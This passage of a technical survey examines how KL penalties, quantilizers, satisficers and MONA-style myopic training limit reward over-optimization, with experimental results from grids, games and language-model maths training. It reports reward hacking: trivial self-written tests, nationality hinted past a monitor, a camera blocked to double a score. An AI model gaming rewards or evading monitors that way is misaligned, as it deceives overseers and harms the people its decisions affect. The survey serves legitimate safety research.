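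The simplest response is to use a reward with an upper limit, as any right-or-wrong reward has. In some fields, the limit has its own drawback. Trading profits, for example, are heavy-tailed, and an agent whose reward stops rising at some profit has no incentive to seek gains beyond it.

Changing the divergence is another reply. The trick above has a χ² of about 100 whether the threshold is a thousand or a million, so a chi-squared limit blocks it where a KL limit doesn't. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study a whole family of such measures, the Rényi divergences, which have an order α. Order 1 is KL divergence, order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities. A limit of infinite order is therefore the quantilizer's cap. In between,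 the best policy ignores options below some threshold t and weights the others by

π₀(a) × (R(a) − t)^(1/(α−1)).

As α grows, the exponent falls towards zero and the weights flatten towards those of a quantilizer. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any order above 1, a fixed limit on divergence keeps the reward gain finite if the tail thins out faster than a power law. They also trained a small language model on rewards they had made heavy-tailed. The relationship between the proxy reward and a stronger reward model's scores was steadier with higher orders than with KL.

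It is less clear how much performance a chi-squared penalty gives up in ordinary use. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves an upper bound on the shortfall in which one term grows with the penalty's strength, β, and another shrinks, so a penalty can be too weak as well as too strong. In tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, the choice between chi-squared and KL made little difference when the penalty applied to the agent's actions. In their language-model test, the best chi-squared penalty gave a true reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for KL. Applying the penalty to how often the agent reached each situation, as Kosoy's version of quantilization does, made more difference. In a simulator of insulin treatment, this change raised the KL-regularized agent's true reward from −73,400 to −48,900, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward.

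### When the reference policy is an imitator

In language-model training, the reference policy is usually a model that imitates human writing. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can be close to an imitator without being close to the people it imitates. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator can't rule it out and gives it a small probability. An agent that copies the imitator exactly then has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the people.

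The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives more weight to simpler ones. One explanation is that people act normally until some unprecedented event, and then act to maximize the agent's reward. No past data can count against the second part of this explanation, so its weight relative to the ordinary explanation depends only on how much longer its description is. If the extra description takes 20 bits, the relative weight is about one in a million, and an agent can switch to maximizing after the event with a total KL divergence of about 14 nats, however long it continues. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, and the paper proves that this happens extremely slowly.

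One experiment tested part of the argument by training an agent to play a teacher, with the language model Mixtral as both the reference policy and the simulated student. The agent was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and an empty reply counted as neutral, earning half the maximum reward. With a KL budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent used much of it early on to establish a pattern of mutual silence. Continuing that pattern then added almost no KL divergence. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the unoptimized model to this agent 89% of the time, and to an agent with a 10-nat budget 85% of the time.

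Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, the same factor that β = 0.1 allows in the right-or-wrong case. The researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from real teachers than from the imitator. The experiment shows that a small total KL budget can allow a large and lasting change in behaviour, although Mixtral is not the ideal imitator of the theorem and silence isn't a catastrophe.

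A different divergence doesn't repair a flawed reference policy. An agent that copies the imitator's mistakes exactly has a chi-squared divergence of zero, just as it has a KL divergence of zero. Some alternatives are worse than KL. Total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, treats an increase in a rare option's probability the same as an equal increase in a common one's. An agent with a limit of 0.1 could add 10 percentage points to the probability of the option with the highest proxy reward, even if trusted people would never choose it. A quantilizer is less exposed to the imitator's mistakes than an agent allowed a large KL divergence, because its cap also applies to those mistakes.

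Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. With high probability the set includes the correct explanation, in which case the imitator is never more likely than a person to take a given action. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. The requests become rare over time, but each one takes human labour and causes delay. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman agent achieves.

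### Why real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the result of training to the optimum, and real training usually stops earlier. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a small language model on grade-school maths problems with β = 0.1. After one pass through the training problems, its success rate on separate test problems had risen from 21% to 37.5%. If the model had started at 21% on every problem and reached the optimum, it would have scored above 99.9%. Part of the gap arises because the model barely improved on problems it never solved at first, and part because it was tested on new problems. Incomplete training probably explains much of the rest.

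The method in that experiment, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), also changes the reward. It samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. For right-or-wrong answers the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the exponent 1/β. In theory, β = 0.1 then allows the odds of success to grow by a factor of at least 485 million, and a model that solves a task one time in a million should reach a success rate of 99.8%. But with 16 answers per group, as in Mroueh's experiment, only about one group in 60,000 would contain a right answer to such a task, so training would almost never have a success to reinforce, whatever the penalty.

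Trainers also have to estimate the KL divergence from sampled answers, because computing it exactly would mean summing over every possible answer. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared two common estimates, each used either in the reward or in the training loss. Both estimates give the right divergence on average, but only one of the four combinations changes the model in the right direction on average. Another has an average effect of zero, so it adds noise but no penalty, whatever the value of β. GRPO's usual combination trained stably but doesn't optimize the stated objective. Two experiments that report the same β may therefore have applied quite different penalties.

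Finally, developers often replace the reference policy during training with a more recent version of the model, which resets the penalty to zero. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this so that the model can move well away from its starting point. If training reached the optimum at β = 0.1 in each round, the success rate on a task that the original policy solves once in a million attempts would rise to 2.2% in the first round and 99.8% in the second, the same as if β had been 0.05 from the start. The maximum factor by which any answer's probability could grow, relative to the original reference policy, would rise from 22,000 to 485 million.

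## Small-scale experiments with quantilizing, satisficing and myopic agents

Researchers have tested quantilizers, satisficers and agents with limited foresight mostly in small environments, such as grids and simple games. When the proxy reward was faulty, the milder agents usually did better on the true objective than agents that maximized the proxy. Few of the experiments measured how much performance the milder agents lose when the reward is correct, so there is much less evidence about that.

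### A quantilizer on a 25-tile grid

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) tests a quantilizer on a grid of 25 tiles. At each step, the agent moves one tile or stays put. The grid has one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9 per step. One corrupt tile shows a reward of 1, but its true reward is 0. Every other tile is worth 0.1, and walking into a wall earns 0. An ideal agent would find a goal tile and stay there.

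The quantilizer wanders at random until it has visited every tile. It then picks at random from the tiles whose observed reward is at least δ, goes there and stays. In effect, its reference policy gives every tile the same probability, and q is the share of tiles that reach δ, which is 8% with one goal tile and 20% with four. The researchers compared it with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method that estimates the long-run reward of each move and takes the best one. Their Q-learner made a random move 10% of the time to keep exploring. A third agent, softmax Q-learning, chose every move at random but was more likely to choose moves with higher estimates. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps.

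| Goal tiles | Agent | Observed reward | True reward | Shortfall from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q-learning | 0.923 | 0.009 | 0.891 |
| 1 | Softmax | 0.671 | 0.035 | 0.865 |
| 1 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.838 | 0.378 | 0.522 |
| 1 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.943 | 0.133 | 0.767 |
| 1 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.979 | 0.049 | 0.851 |
| 2 | Q-learning | 0.921 | 0.031 | 0.869 |
| 2 | Softmax | 0.671 | 0.074 | 0.826 |
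| 2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 0.306 |
| 2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.931 | 0.621 | 0.279 |
| 2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.944 | 0.504 | 0.396 |
| 4 | Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 | 0.891 |
| 4 | Softmax | 0.657 | 0.111 | 0.789 |
| 4 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.918 | 0.738 | 0.162 |
| 4 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.666 | 0.234 |
| 4 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 | 0.135 |

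With four goal tiles, the quantilizers had over 70 times Q-learning's true reward and nearly the same observed reward. They still averaged 0.135 to 0.234 less than an ideal agent. A quantilizer that picks the corrupt tile stays there for the rest of the run, so results varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.39. Q-learning's random moves kept taking it off the corrupt tile, so comparing the quantilizers with it understates how much observed reward they lost. An agent that never left that tile would get an observed reward of 1, and across the whole table the quantilizers got 0.02 to 0.16 less than that.

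The thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 should have produced the same results, because no tile has an observed reward between 0.1 and 0.9 and all three therefore leave the same tiles to choose from. Picking among those tiles with equal probability gives an average true reward of 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The measurements with two and four goal tiles are close to this. With one goal tile, the measured rewards of 0.133 and 0.049 are much too low to be chance over 100 runs, so the program probably differed from the published definition. The differences between thresholds are therefore poor evidence about how strict a quantilizer should be.

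The experiment illustrates a theorem from the same paper. Suppose at most m states are corrupt and M states reach the threshold. The quantilizer then lands on an honest state with probability at least 1 − m/M and earns at least δ there, so its average true reward is at least

δ(1 − m/M).

If good states are common enough that, for every δ, at most a fraction δ of the N states have a value below δ, then the best threshold is 1 − √(m/N) and the guarantee becomes (1 − √(m/N))². With one corrupt state in a thousand, the guarantee is about 0.94 out of a possible 1. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can get almost no true reward.

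For the 25-tile grid, the formula gives a threshold of 0.8 and a guaranteed true reward of 0.64. The quantilizers exceeded 0.64 with four goal tiles, but the guarantee doesn't strictly apply, because at least 20 of the 25 tiles are worth only 0.1. The more general guarantee, δ(1 − m/M), does apply. With one goal tile, it is 0.25 at δ = 0.5 and 0.4 at δ = 0.8. Both measurements are well below these values, which is another sign that the program didn't match the definition.

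Softmax is also random, but it did badly because it chooses among moves rather than states. If 99 of 100 moves lead to a corrupt state and one leads to a good state, an agent that picks moves at random will nearly always reach the corrupt one. A quantilizer that picks at random between the two states reaches the good one half the time.

Few real tasks allow an agent to collect reward by standing still. Everitt and colleagues also define a quantilizer for tasks that require moving around, but it has to estimate the value of every fixed policy, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use. Its guarantee is weak when the agent spends much of its time moving between rewarding states. They speculate about one larger case, a boat-racing game in which a trained agent circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and lost every race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so a quantilizer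 might choose among the many winning routes and give up about that much of the score.

### Learning from people's best attempts

Carey tested quantilizers on three harder tasks, with human demonstrations as the reference policy. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach a finishing line in as few steps as possible, but the proxy reward is how far right it is at each step. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot should stay up and travel forward, but the proxy is how far it leans forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, and true performance is that score minus a penalty for the share of time the ball spends between the two upper-right bumpers, where a player can trap it and collect points indefinitely.

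Carey played Mountain Car himself to record 901 demonstrations. He and a student volunteer recorded 3,835 for Hopper in about four hours, and he took 380 for Video Pinball from a public collection of people's Atari games. He built each quantilizer by training a neural network to imitate only the top fraction q of the demonstrations, with q ranging from 0.5 down to 0.01. Over five training runs with different random seeds, he compared these agents with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learner that maximized the proxy.

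The maximizers hacked all three rewards. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. Quantilizers had higher true performance than the maximizer in every task. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat the plain imitator, but those with larger q hardly did better than the imitator. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms baselines on these tasks, but the maximizer is the only baseline it outperformed in all three.

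Video Pinball was the only task in which Carey's theorems gave quantilizers a guarantee. But making q smaller didn't clearly raise even the proxy reward there, so the trained networks weren't doing what a quantilizer should. A shortage of examples may explain part of this, since the top 1% is about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. A small q leaves the network with less to learn from, a practical drawback that the theory doesn't account for.

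The comparison didn't include an agent trained on the true reward, so we can't tell how far the quantilizers fell below an ideal optimizer. Carey could have measured this at least in Mountain Car, where he chose the learning method because it performed well when trained on the true reward, but he didn't report its score.

### When a target saves exploration

Researchers usually study satisficers in multi-armed bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among several arms whose average rewards it doesn't know. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best arm. A maximizer has to keep checking arms that look worse, since one of them might be the best, so its expected regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of trials. A satisficer can stop checking once it is confident that an arm meets its target. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit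 problems* (2015) shows that a satisficer's loss can stay bounded however long it plays, if the designer accepts a set chance of error. This is partly because an error within the accepted chance doesn't count as a loss.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, kept the ordinary definition of regret. Their agent always picks the arm with the highest value of

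n × (average reward so far − target),

where n is how often it has tried that arm. While every arm is below the target, all the values are negative, and the rule favours arms with few trials. Once some arms are above the target, it favours the one with the best record over many trials. They prove that the agent eventually settles on arms that beat the target. If the target lies between the best and second-best arms, its total regret also has a finite limit. For two arms that pay out 51% and 49% of the time, their formula puts the limit at about 50 rewards, no matter how long the agent plays.

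In simulations with 100 arms, this agent had less regret than two standard maximizing methods, whose regret kept growing. However, its target was set halfway between the two best arms, a value a designer would seldom know, and the researchers call this a type of cheating.

*Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) presents a method, SELECT, that doesn't need that knowledge. SELECT runs an ordinary learning algorithm for a while, picks one of the arms that algorithm tried, and tests it repeatedly. It keeps the arm while a cautious estimate of its average reward stays above the target. If the estimate drops below, SELECT starts a new, longer round. The paper measures "satisficing regret", which counts only how far the chosen arms fall below the target. If any arm beats the target, the expected total shortfall has a fixed limit. The limit rises as the target approaches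 the best arm's average reward, roughly doubling when the gap between them halves, and in the worst case no algorithm can avoid this.

The simulation had four arms with average rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With a target of 0.7, SELECT's shortfall almost stopped growing after about 2,500 trials, while the shortfall of Thompson sampling, a standard maximizing method, kept rising. With an impossible target of 1.5, SELECT fell back on its underlying algorithm, and when that was Thompson sampling, SELECT lost about as much as Thompson sampling alone.

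Only the 0.8 arm meets a target of 0.7, so this satisficer eventually chooses the same arm as a maximizer. With a target of 0.5, it could settle on the 0.6 arm and lose 0.2 per trial, or 1,400 over 7,000 trials, none of which counts as satisficing regret. If each arm's reward is either 1 or 0, the standard logarithmic formula gives a total loss of only about 33 for an efficient maximizer. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the target was 0.3 and the best option was worth 1, so an agent could meet the target and still miss 70% of the available reward. For reachable targets, they reported only the shortfall below the target, so they did not measure how much reward the agent loses relative to a maximizer.

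A satisficer has much less to lose in their pricing example. They fitted a demand curve to a year of organic avocado sales in New York and had the agents set prices. Revenue on the curve peaks at about $34,900 a week with a price of $2.13, and the target is $32,800. Any price between $1.61 and $2.65 meets the target, and every weekly average price in the data falls in that range. A satisficer that meets the target loses at most 6% of peak revenue. SELECT's shortfall levelled off after about 3,000 trials, unlike that of the maximizing methods. When the target was out of reach, SELECT had slightly less ordinary regret than LinUCB, the maximizing method it was built on, because it explored less in its early rounds.

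A target reduces exploration the most when many options meet it, but this usually also lets the agent settle for an option far worse than the best one. Avocado pricing is an exception because revenue changes little near its peak, so a wide range of prices earns almost as much as the best price.

### Agents that aim for a range

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) deals with tasks in which several quantities matter at once and each action changes the situation for the next, unlike in a bandit problem. The user specifies an aspiration set, a range of acceptable totals. For example, the agent might have to buy ten apples or oranges for at most €1 each.

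The algorithm first finds a few reference policies whose expected totals surround a point in the aspiration set. These policies are used only for calculation, and the agent does not have to stay near them. At each step, the algorithm sets an aspiration for every action under consideration and mixes the actions so that the expected totals remain inside the set. Often many mixtures meet this condition, so the designer can favour actions that have fewer side effects or are closer to some default behaviour.

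The agent is certain to meet any achievable aspiration on average, but not every time. It could satisfy an order for ten pieces of fruit by buying none half the time and twenty the other half, so the researchers suggest also favouring actions with low variance. The method needs a complete model of a finite world in which no situation recurs. Their simulations used randomly generated tree-shaped worlds to test how quickly the algorithm finds its reference policies. The number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities. The researchers didn't compare the agent's performance with a maximizer's.

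With a single quantity, the designer also has to decide what happens above the target. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if the benefit only grows more slowly there, the agent still has a reason to maximize. They suggest a utility that falls once the total passes the target, such as −|ω − total reward|, where ω is the target. In the sales example, with a target of $900,000, a plan worth $950,000 would score the same as one worth $850,000. The user of such an agent decides in advance how much proxy reward to give up. Vamplew and colleagues ran no experiments on this proposal.

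### Satisficing on secondary goals in language models

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models with about seven billion parameters. Its method, SITAlign, adjusts the probability of each next token (a word or part of a word) during text generation, without retraining the model. It maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, minus a KL penalty, while requiring a second reward, such as harmlessness, only to reach a threshold.

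The argument for a threshold starts from a small test in which a scoring model gave answers harmlessness scores between −36 and 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless, so pushing the score much higher would bring little benefit. But a threshold that lets through several harmful answers in a hundred would be too low for many products.

GPT-4 then compared answers from several methods with a baseline model's answers, and each method's win-tie rate was the share of comparisons it won or tied. On prompts from a safety dataset, SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than MOD's, a method that maximizes a weighted mix of both rewards. In a test with humour as the second goal, the margin was about 10%. MOD did better on the second goal in both tests. Raising SITAlign's threshold made its answers less helpful.

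The 22.3% gain therefore comes from requiring less harmlessness. SITAlign still maximizes helpfulness, and only the KL penalty and the harmlessness threshold protect it if the helpfulness score is wrong. The paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces over-optimization. SITAlign also needs a lot of computation at inference time, because for each token it considers ten candidates and generates continuations to estimate every reward for each candidate.

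### Limiting how far ahead an agent plans

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) limits an agent's foresight. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to set up a reward hack several steps in advance. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the future. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer before its results are known. In each of the three tasks below, the researchers gave both methods the same rewards, so the limit on foresight was the only intended difference.

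Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It could earn up to 1 point for valid and correct tests, even if they missed most of the problem, and up to 1 more for the share of tests its code passed. Ordinary training taught the model to write trivial tests, which made the second step easy. The ordinarily trained model had a higher observed reward than the MONA model, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers ran each method ten times. They told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because otherwise it would have had little to learn, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence about normal training.

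In a loan-review task, the model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality and then accept or reject it from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, the decision marked correct matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and the applicant's nationality every time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, but the ordinarily trained model learned to hint at it, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance dropped sharply and the MONA model's did not. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, so by the intended standard its limit barely reduced performance. The ordinarily trained model's decisions were more accurate on the original data because it used nationality.

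In one experiment, an agent on a grid earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The agent could block the camera with one box and then score with both, earning nearly twice the intended reward. Agents that optimized over many steps learned to do this, while a MONA agent with accurate guidance pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers added random errors to the guidance, the agent needed a longer planning horizon to complete the task at all. Even with large errors, though, some horizons were long enough for the task and too short for the hack. How much performance short-sighted training loses thus depends heavily on how well the overseer can judge the future.

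The overseer's judgement also has to be independent of results. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers replaced that judgement with the outcome when a fixed copy of the model finished each application. The agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the copy responded to those signals. This result rules out using such outcomes, one of the cheapest ways to automate approval. Using human judgement, or a model trained to reproduce it, adds to the cost of training.

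Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less observed reward than ordinary training, almost by definition, and to miss good strategies that no overseer would recognize. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder. For the systems of early 2025, they advised developers to improve monitoring before resorting to MONA. The method also does not prevent single-step hacks, such as flattering a user or writing code that hard-codes the answers the tests expect.

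### What small test worlds can measure

In a small environment, the researcher specifies the true reward, so true performance is easy to measure. Small environments can also expose design flaws. If an agent planning over just two steps can get around a safeguard, a developer has no reason to trust that safeguard with a more capable agent.

These experiments are much less informative about how much performance is lost, because the researcher also decides where the reward errors go. Everitt and colleagues gave their corrupt tile the highest observed reward. If its observed reward had been 0.85, Q-learning would have settled on a goal tile and earned a true reward above 0.8. With one goal tile, the quantilizer would still have picked the corrupt tile half the time and averaged 0.45.

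Their grid also has no mediocre goals, so a quantilizer loses nothing there when no rewards are corrupt. Suppose instead that one goal tile is worth 0.9, three are worth 0.5, and δ is 0.5. Without a corrupt tile, the quantilizer averages 0.6 and a maximizer gets 0.9. With a corrupt tile that shows a reward of 1 but is worth 0, the quantilizer averages 0.48 and the maximizer gets 0. The quantilizer does better on average only if more than about 38% of grids contain a corrupt tile. For a commercial task, the equivalent figure is how often the top-scoring option is bad, and a researcher can't learn that from a world built to contain such an option.

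The tasks were also too easy to test the most serious performance loss that theory predicts, which is failure on long tasks that the reference policy almost never completes. The quantilizer on the grid could visit all 25 tiles before choosing one. MONA's two language-model tasks had two steps each. Carey's games were longer, but his quantilizers learned from people who could already play them.

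## KL penalties in language-model training with checkable answers

Problems with checkable answers, mostly in maths and programming, give the clearest measurements of how much a KL penalty reduces performance. A checkable reward is so close to the true goal that there are few scoring errors for the penalty to guard against. If a penalized model solves fewer new problems than an unpenalized one, most of the shortfall is therefore a loss in true performance. In published experiments, this loss ranges from too small to measure to large enough to see on a graph. In some runs, training went wrong without the penalty.

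The proxy can be faulty even when answers can be checked. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant of maths training that ignored any answer cut off by the length limit. The model became more accurate on the answers it finished but finished fewer of them, and its overall accuracy fell.

### How a very small β can still matter

Developers who keep the penalty in this kind of training usually set it very low. In the experiments below that report β, it is 0.001 or 0.0001, compared with 0.1 in many of the theoretical examples. By the formula for the odds of success, β = 0.001 lets the odds grow by a factor of up to e^1000, a number with 435 digits. A model trained to the optimum would therefore lose no measurable performance, so any loss must come from real training falling short of the optimum.

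Long answers probably explain part of it. KL divergence adds up over tokens, and the models that He and colleagues started from write more than 10,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2024, a US competition exam. If training shifts such a model by an average of 0.05 nats per token, the total is 500 nats. With β = 0.001, the penalty is then 0.5, half the reward for a right answer. The best policy under the penalty would avoid nearly all of this drift, but real training doesn't because each update also changes the probabilities of many tokens that don't affect whether the answer is right.

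A KL penalty with β = 0.001 guarantees very little, because it lets any single answer's probability grow by a factor of up to e^1000. A small measured drop in performance at this β is therefore weak evidence about how much performance would drop under a penalty strong enough to rule anything out.

### Experiments that favour removal

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which had learned only to predict text. With the seven-billion-parameter (7B) model, they tried subtracting the KL penalty from the reward, adding it to the training loss as a separate term, and leaving it out. The unpenalized model had the best average score on AIME 2024, MATH500 (a broader maths test) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), and it learned to write longer answers. Leaving out the penalty also worked better for a Llama 3.1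 model already trained to follow instructions. The paper shows these results only as curves and doesn't state the penalty's weight, β, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Their larger, 32B model, trained without a KL penalty, scored 48.1% on AIME 2024. A model that DeepSeek trained from the same base scored 47.0% and took ten times as many training steps. The two projects used different training algorithms, so the shorter training can't be attributed to the missing penalty.

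Hu and colleagues also object that a KL penalty slows training, uses computing power and gives the developer another setting to tune. Zhang and colleagues avoid some of this by computing the reference policy's probabilities in advance and storing them, so that only the model in training has to stay in the graphics processors' memory.

"Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report" describes the most direct test of removing the KL penalty from the training of a model that could already reason at length. The model was a 7B Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger reasoning model, R1. The Skywork team first trained it with a penalty coefficient of β = 0.001, then continued from the same point in two separate runs, one with β = 0.001 and one with β = 0. In the penalized run, the KL divergence fell rapidly towards zero, meaning the model was returning to its starting behaviour,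 and its AIME 2024 score stopped improving much. The unpenalized run did better, though again the evidence is a graph. The team used β = 0 throughout training for all the Skywork-OR1 models it released. The 7B model scored 70.2% on AIME 2024, but there is no penalized version of it for comparison.

It is odd that such a light penalty undid earlier learning. One possible reason is how GRPO, the usual training method here, learns from groups of answers. If all 16 answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, the reward doesn't distinguish between them, so only the penalty has any effect. As the model improves, more groups are entirely right, and the penalty gains influence even though β stays the same. He and colleagues know about this problem and normally drop such groups from each batch. However, their formula for the penalized run sums the penalty over the whole batch. If their code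 did the same, the penalty would have had a stronger effect.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 4B Qwen3 model on competition maths with two strengths of penalty. The weaker penalty, β = 0.0001, gave better scores than β = 0.001 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, along with longer answers. This is limited evidence about ordinary KL penalties, because their penalty used KL(π₀‖π), the divergence with the two policies swapped, and the reference policy changed during training. Performance also recovered in a further run that kept the original reference policy throughout, but with much less varied output. Refreshing the reference policy therefore doesn't seem to have been essential to the recovery.

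### A comparison with scores on both sides

In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) report scores with and without the KL penalty. They trained a 1.7B Qwen3 model for 500 steps with a version of GRPO and tested it on five sets of maths problems, from primary-school exercises to past AIME papers. Before this training, the model's average accuracy was 41.48%. The table gives its average accuracy after training with each of three rewards.

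| Reward | Accuracy, β = 0.001 | Accuracy, no penalty | Change from removal | Average answer length in tokens, with and without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 53.37% | 53.97% | +0.60 | 763 and 779 |
| Correct answer, with a bonus for brevity | 52.64% | 52.82% | +0.18 | 572 and 634 |
| Correct answer, with a self-aligned bonus | 54.13% | 53.31% | −0.82 | 602 and 560 |

With the plain reward, the penalized model kept 95% of the unpenalized model's improvement. Nearly all of the 0.60-point difference comes from two of the five tests. Removing the KL penalty raised accuracy by 2.06 points on a set of reworded primary-school problems and by 1.00 point on MATH, but lowered it by 0.32 points on the AIME problems.

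The third reward isn't fully checkable. It includes a bonus that grows with how much seeing the question raises the model's probability of writing the answer. This favours concise answers that use the details of the question, but a wrong answer can still earn most of the bonus. Without the KL penalty, answers became shorter and less accurate, and Han and colleagues suggest that the bonus dominated training. If so, the penalty improved true performance here by limiting how far the model optimized a score that only partly matched the goal. The effect is small, though, and one comparison can't establish it.

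These runs also lasted only 500 steps, on a small model with answers capped at 4,096 tokens. A model has less time to drift in a short run, and less divergence accumulates over a few hundred tokens than over 10,000. The comparison may therefore understate how much the penalty reduces performance in long training runs like those at Skywork.

### Runs that went better with a penalty

The main argument for keeping the KL penalty in maths training is that it keeps the model's output varied. The usual measure of variety is entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a), which is zero when the model always makes the same choice. Reinforcement learning often reduces entropy sharply in its first few hundred steps, which leaves GRPO with too few differences between answers to learn from.

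A KL penalty counters this directly. The definition of KL divergence can be rewritten as

KL(π‖π₀) = −H(π) − Σ π(a) ln π₀(a),

so a deduction of β times the divergence includes a bonus of β times the entropy. The other term rewards the model for choosing what the reference policy would find likely.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA relied on this effect in *Scaling Up RL*. They trained a 1.5B model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on maths, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instructions, with β = 0.0001. In a side experiment, entropy fell early and stayed low under standard GRPO with no penalty. The light penalty slowed the fall. So did relaxing a limit on how much an update can raise the probability of unlikely tokens, and adding an entropy bonus only when entropy drops below a target. The researchers chose to combine the relaxed limit with the KL penalty. They compared the four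 settings by entropy and didn't measure how many more problems the penalty helped the model solve.

Even with the penalty, the model's scores on competitive programming problems dropped sharply when the team extended the first run. The team then did a hard reset, which refreshes the reference policy and clears the optimizer's record of past updates. Scores started to rise again with the same settings. The team carried out at least three resets, and the final model beat its starting point by 14.7% on maths benchmarks and 13.9% on coding.

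Refreshing the reference policy weakens the penalty, so this result fits the view that a fixed reference eventually limits the model's improvement. But restarting the optimizer could also explain the recovery, and the team used some of the pauses to change other settings, such as the number of answers per question. A run that resets only the optimizer would help separate its effect from that of the new reference.

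Liu and colleagues suggest that their experience differs from that of teams who dropped the penalty because those teams often start from base models, which have to change a great deal to learn long reasoning. A model that already reasons well, they argue, benefits from staying close to where it began. The Skywork result doesn't fit this explanation well. The Skywork team also started from a model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, a larger version of the one NVIDIA used, and still did better without the penalty. Two other differences between the projects seem more important. Skywork's β was ten times as large as NVIDIA's, and its training included a separate entropy bonus, which already provided much of the benefit that NVIDIA got from the penalty.

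Removing the KL penalty has worked much less well for some models. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-VL models to answer questions about videos of rooms, such as how many chairs there are or how far the table is from the door. They report that training easily collapsed without the penalty (β = 0) but was stable with a small one (β = 0.0001). With the penalty, the 2B model's average score on a spatial-reasoning test rose from 23.3% to 35.4%.

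Their evidence for the collapse is a graph of the format reward, which a model earns by putting its reasoning and answer inside the right tags. The best model in the paper trained with a simpler prompt that had no format reward, so the graph must come from a different setup. The paper also reports no test score for a model trained at β = 0. The experiment does show that a light penalty can determine whether a run works at all, and in that case the penalty reduces training effort, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The researchers suspect the problem may be specific to spatial reasoning.

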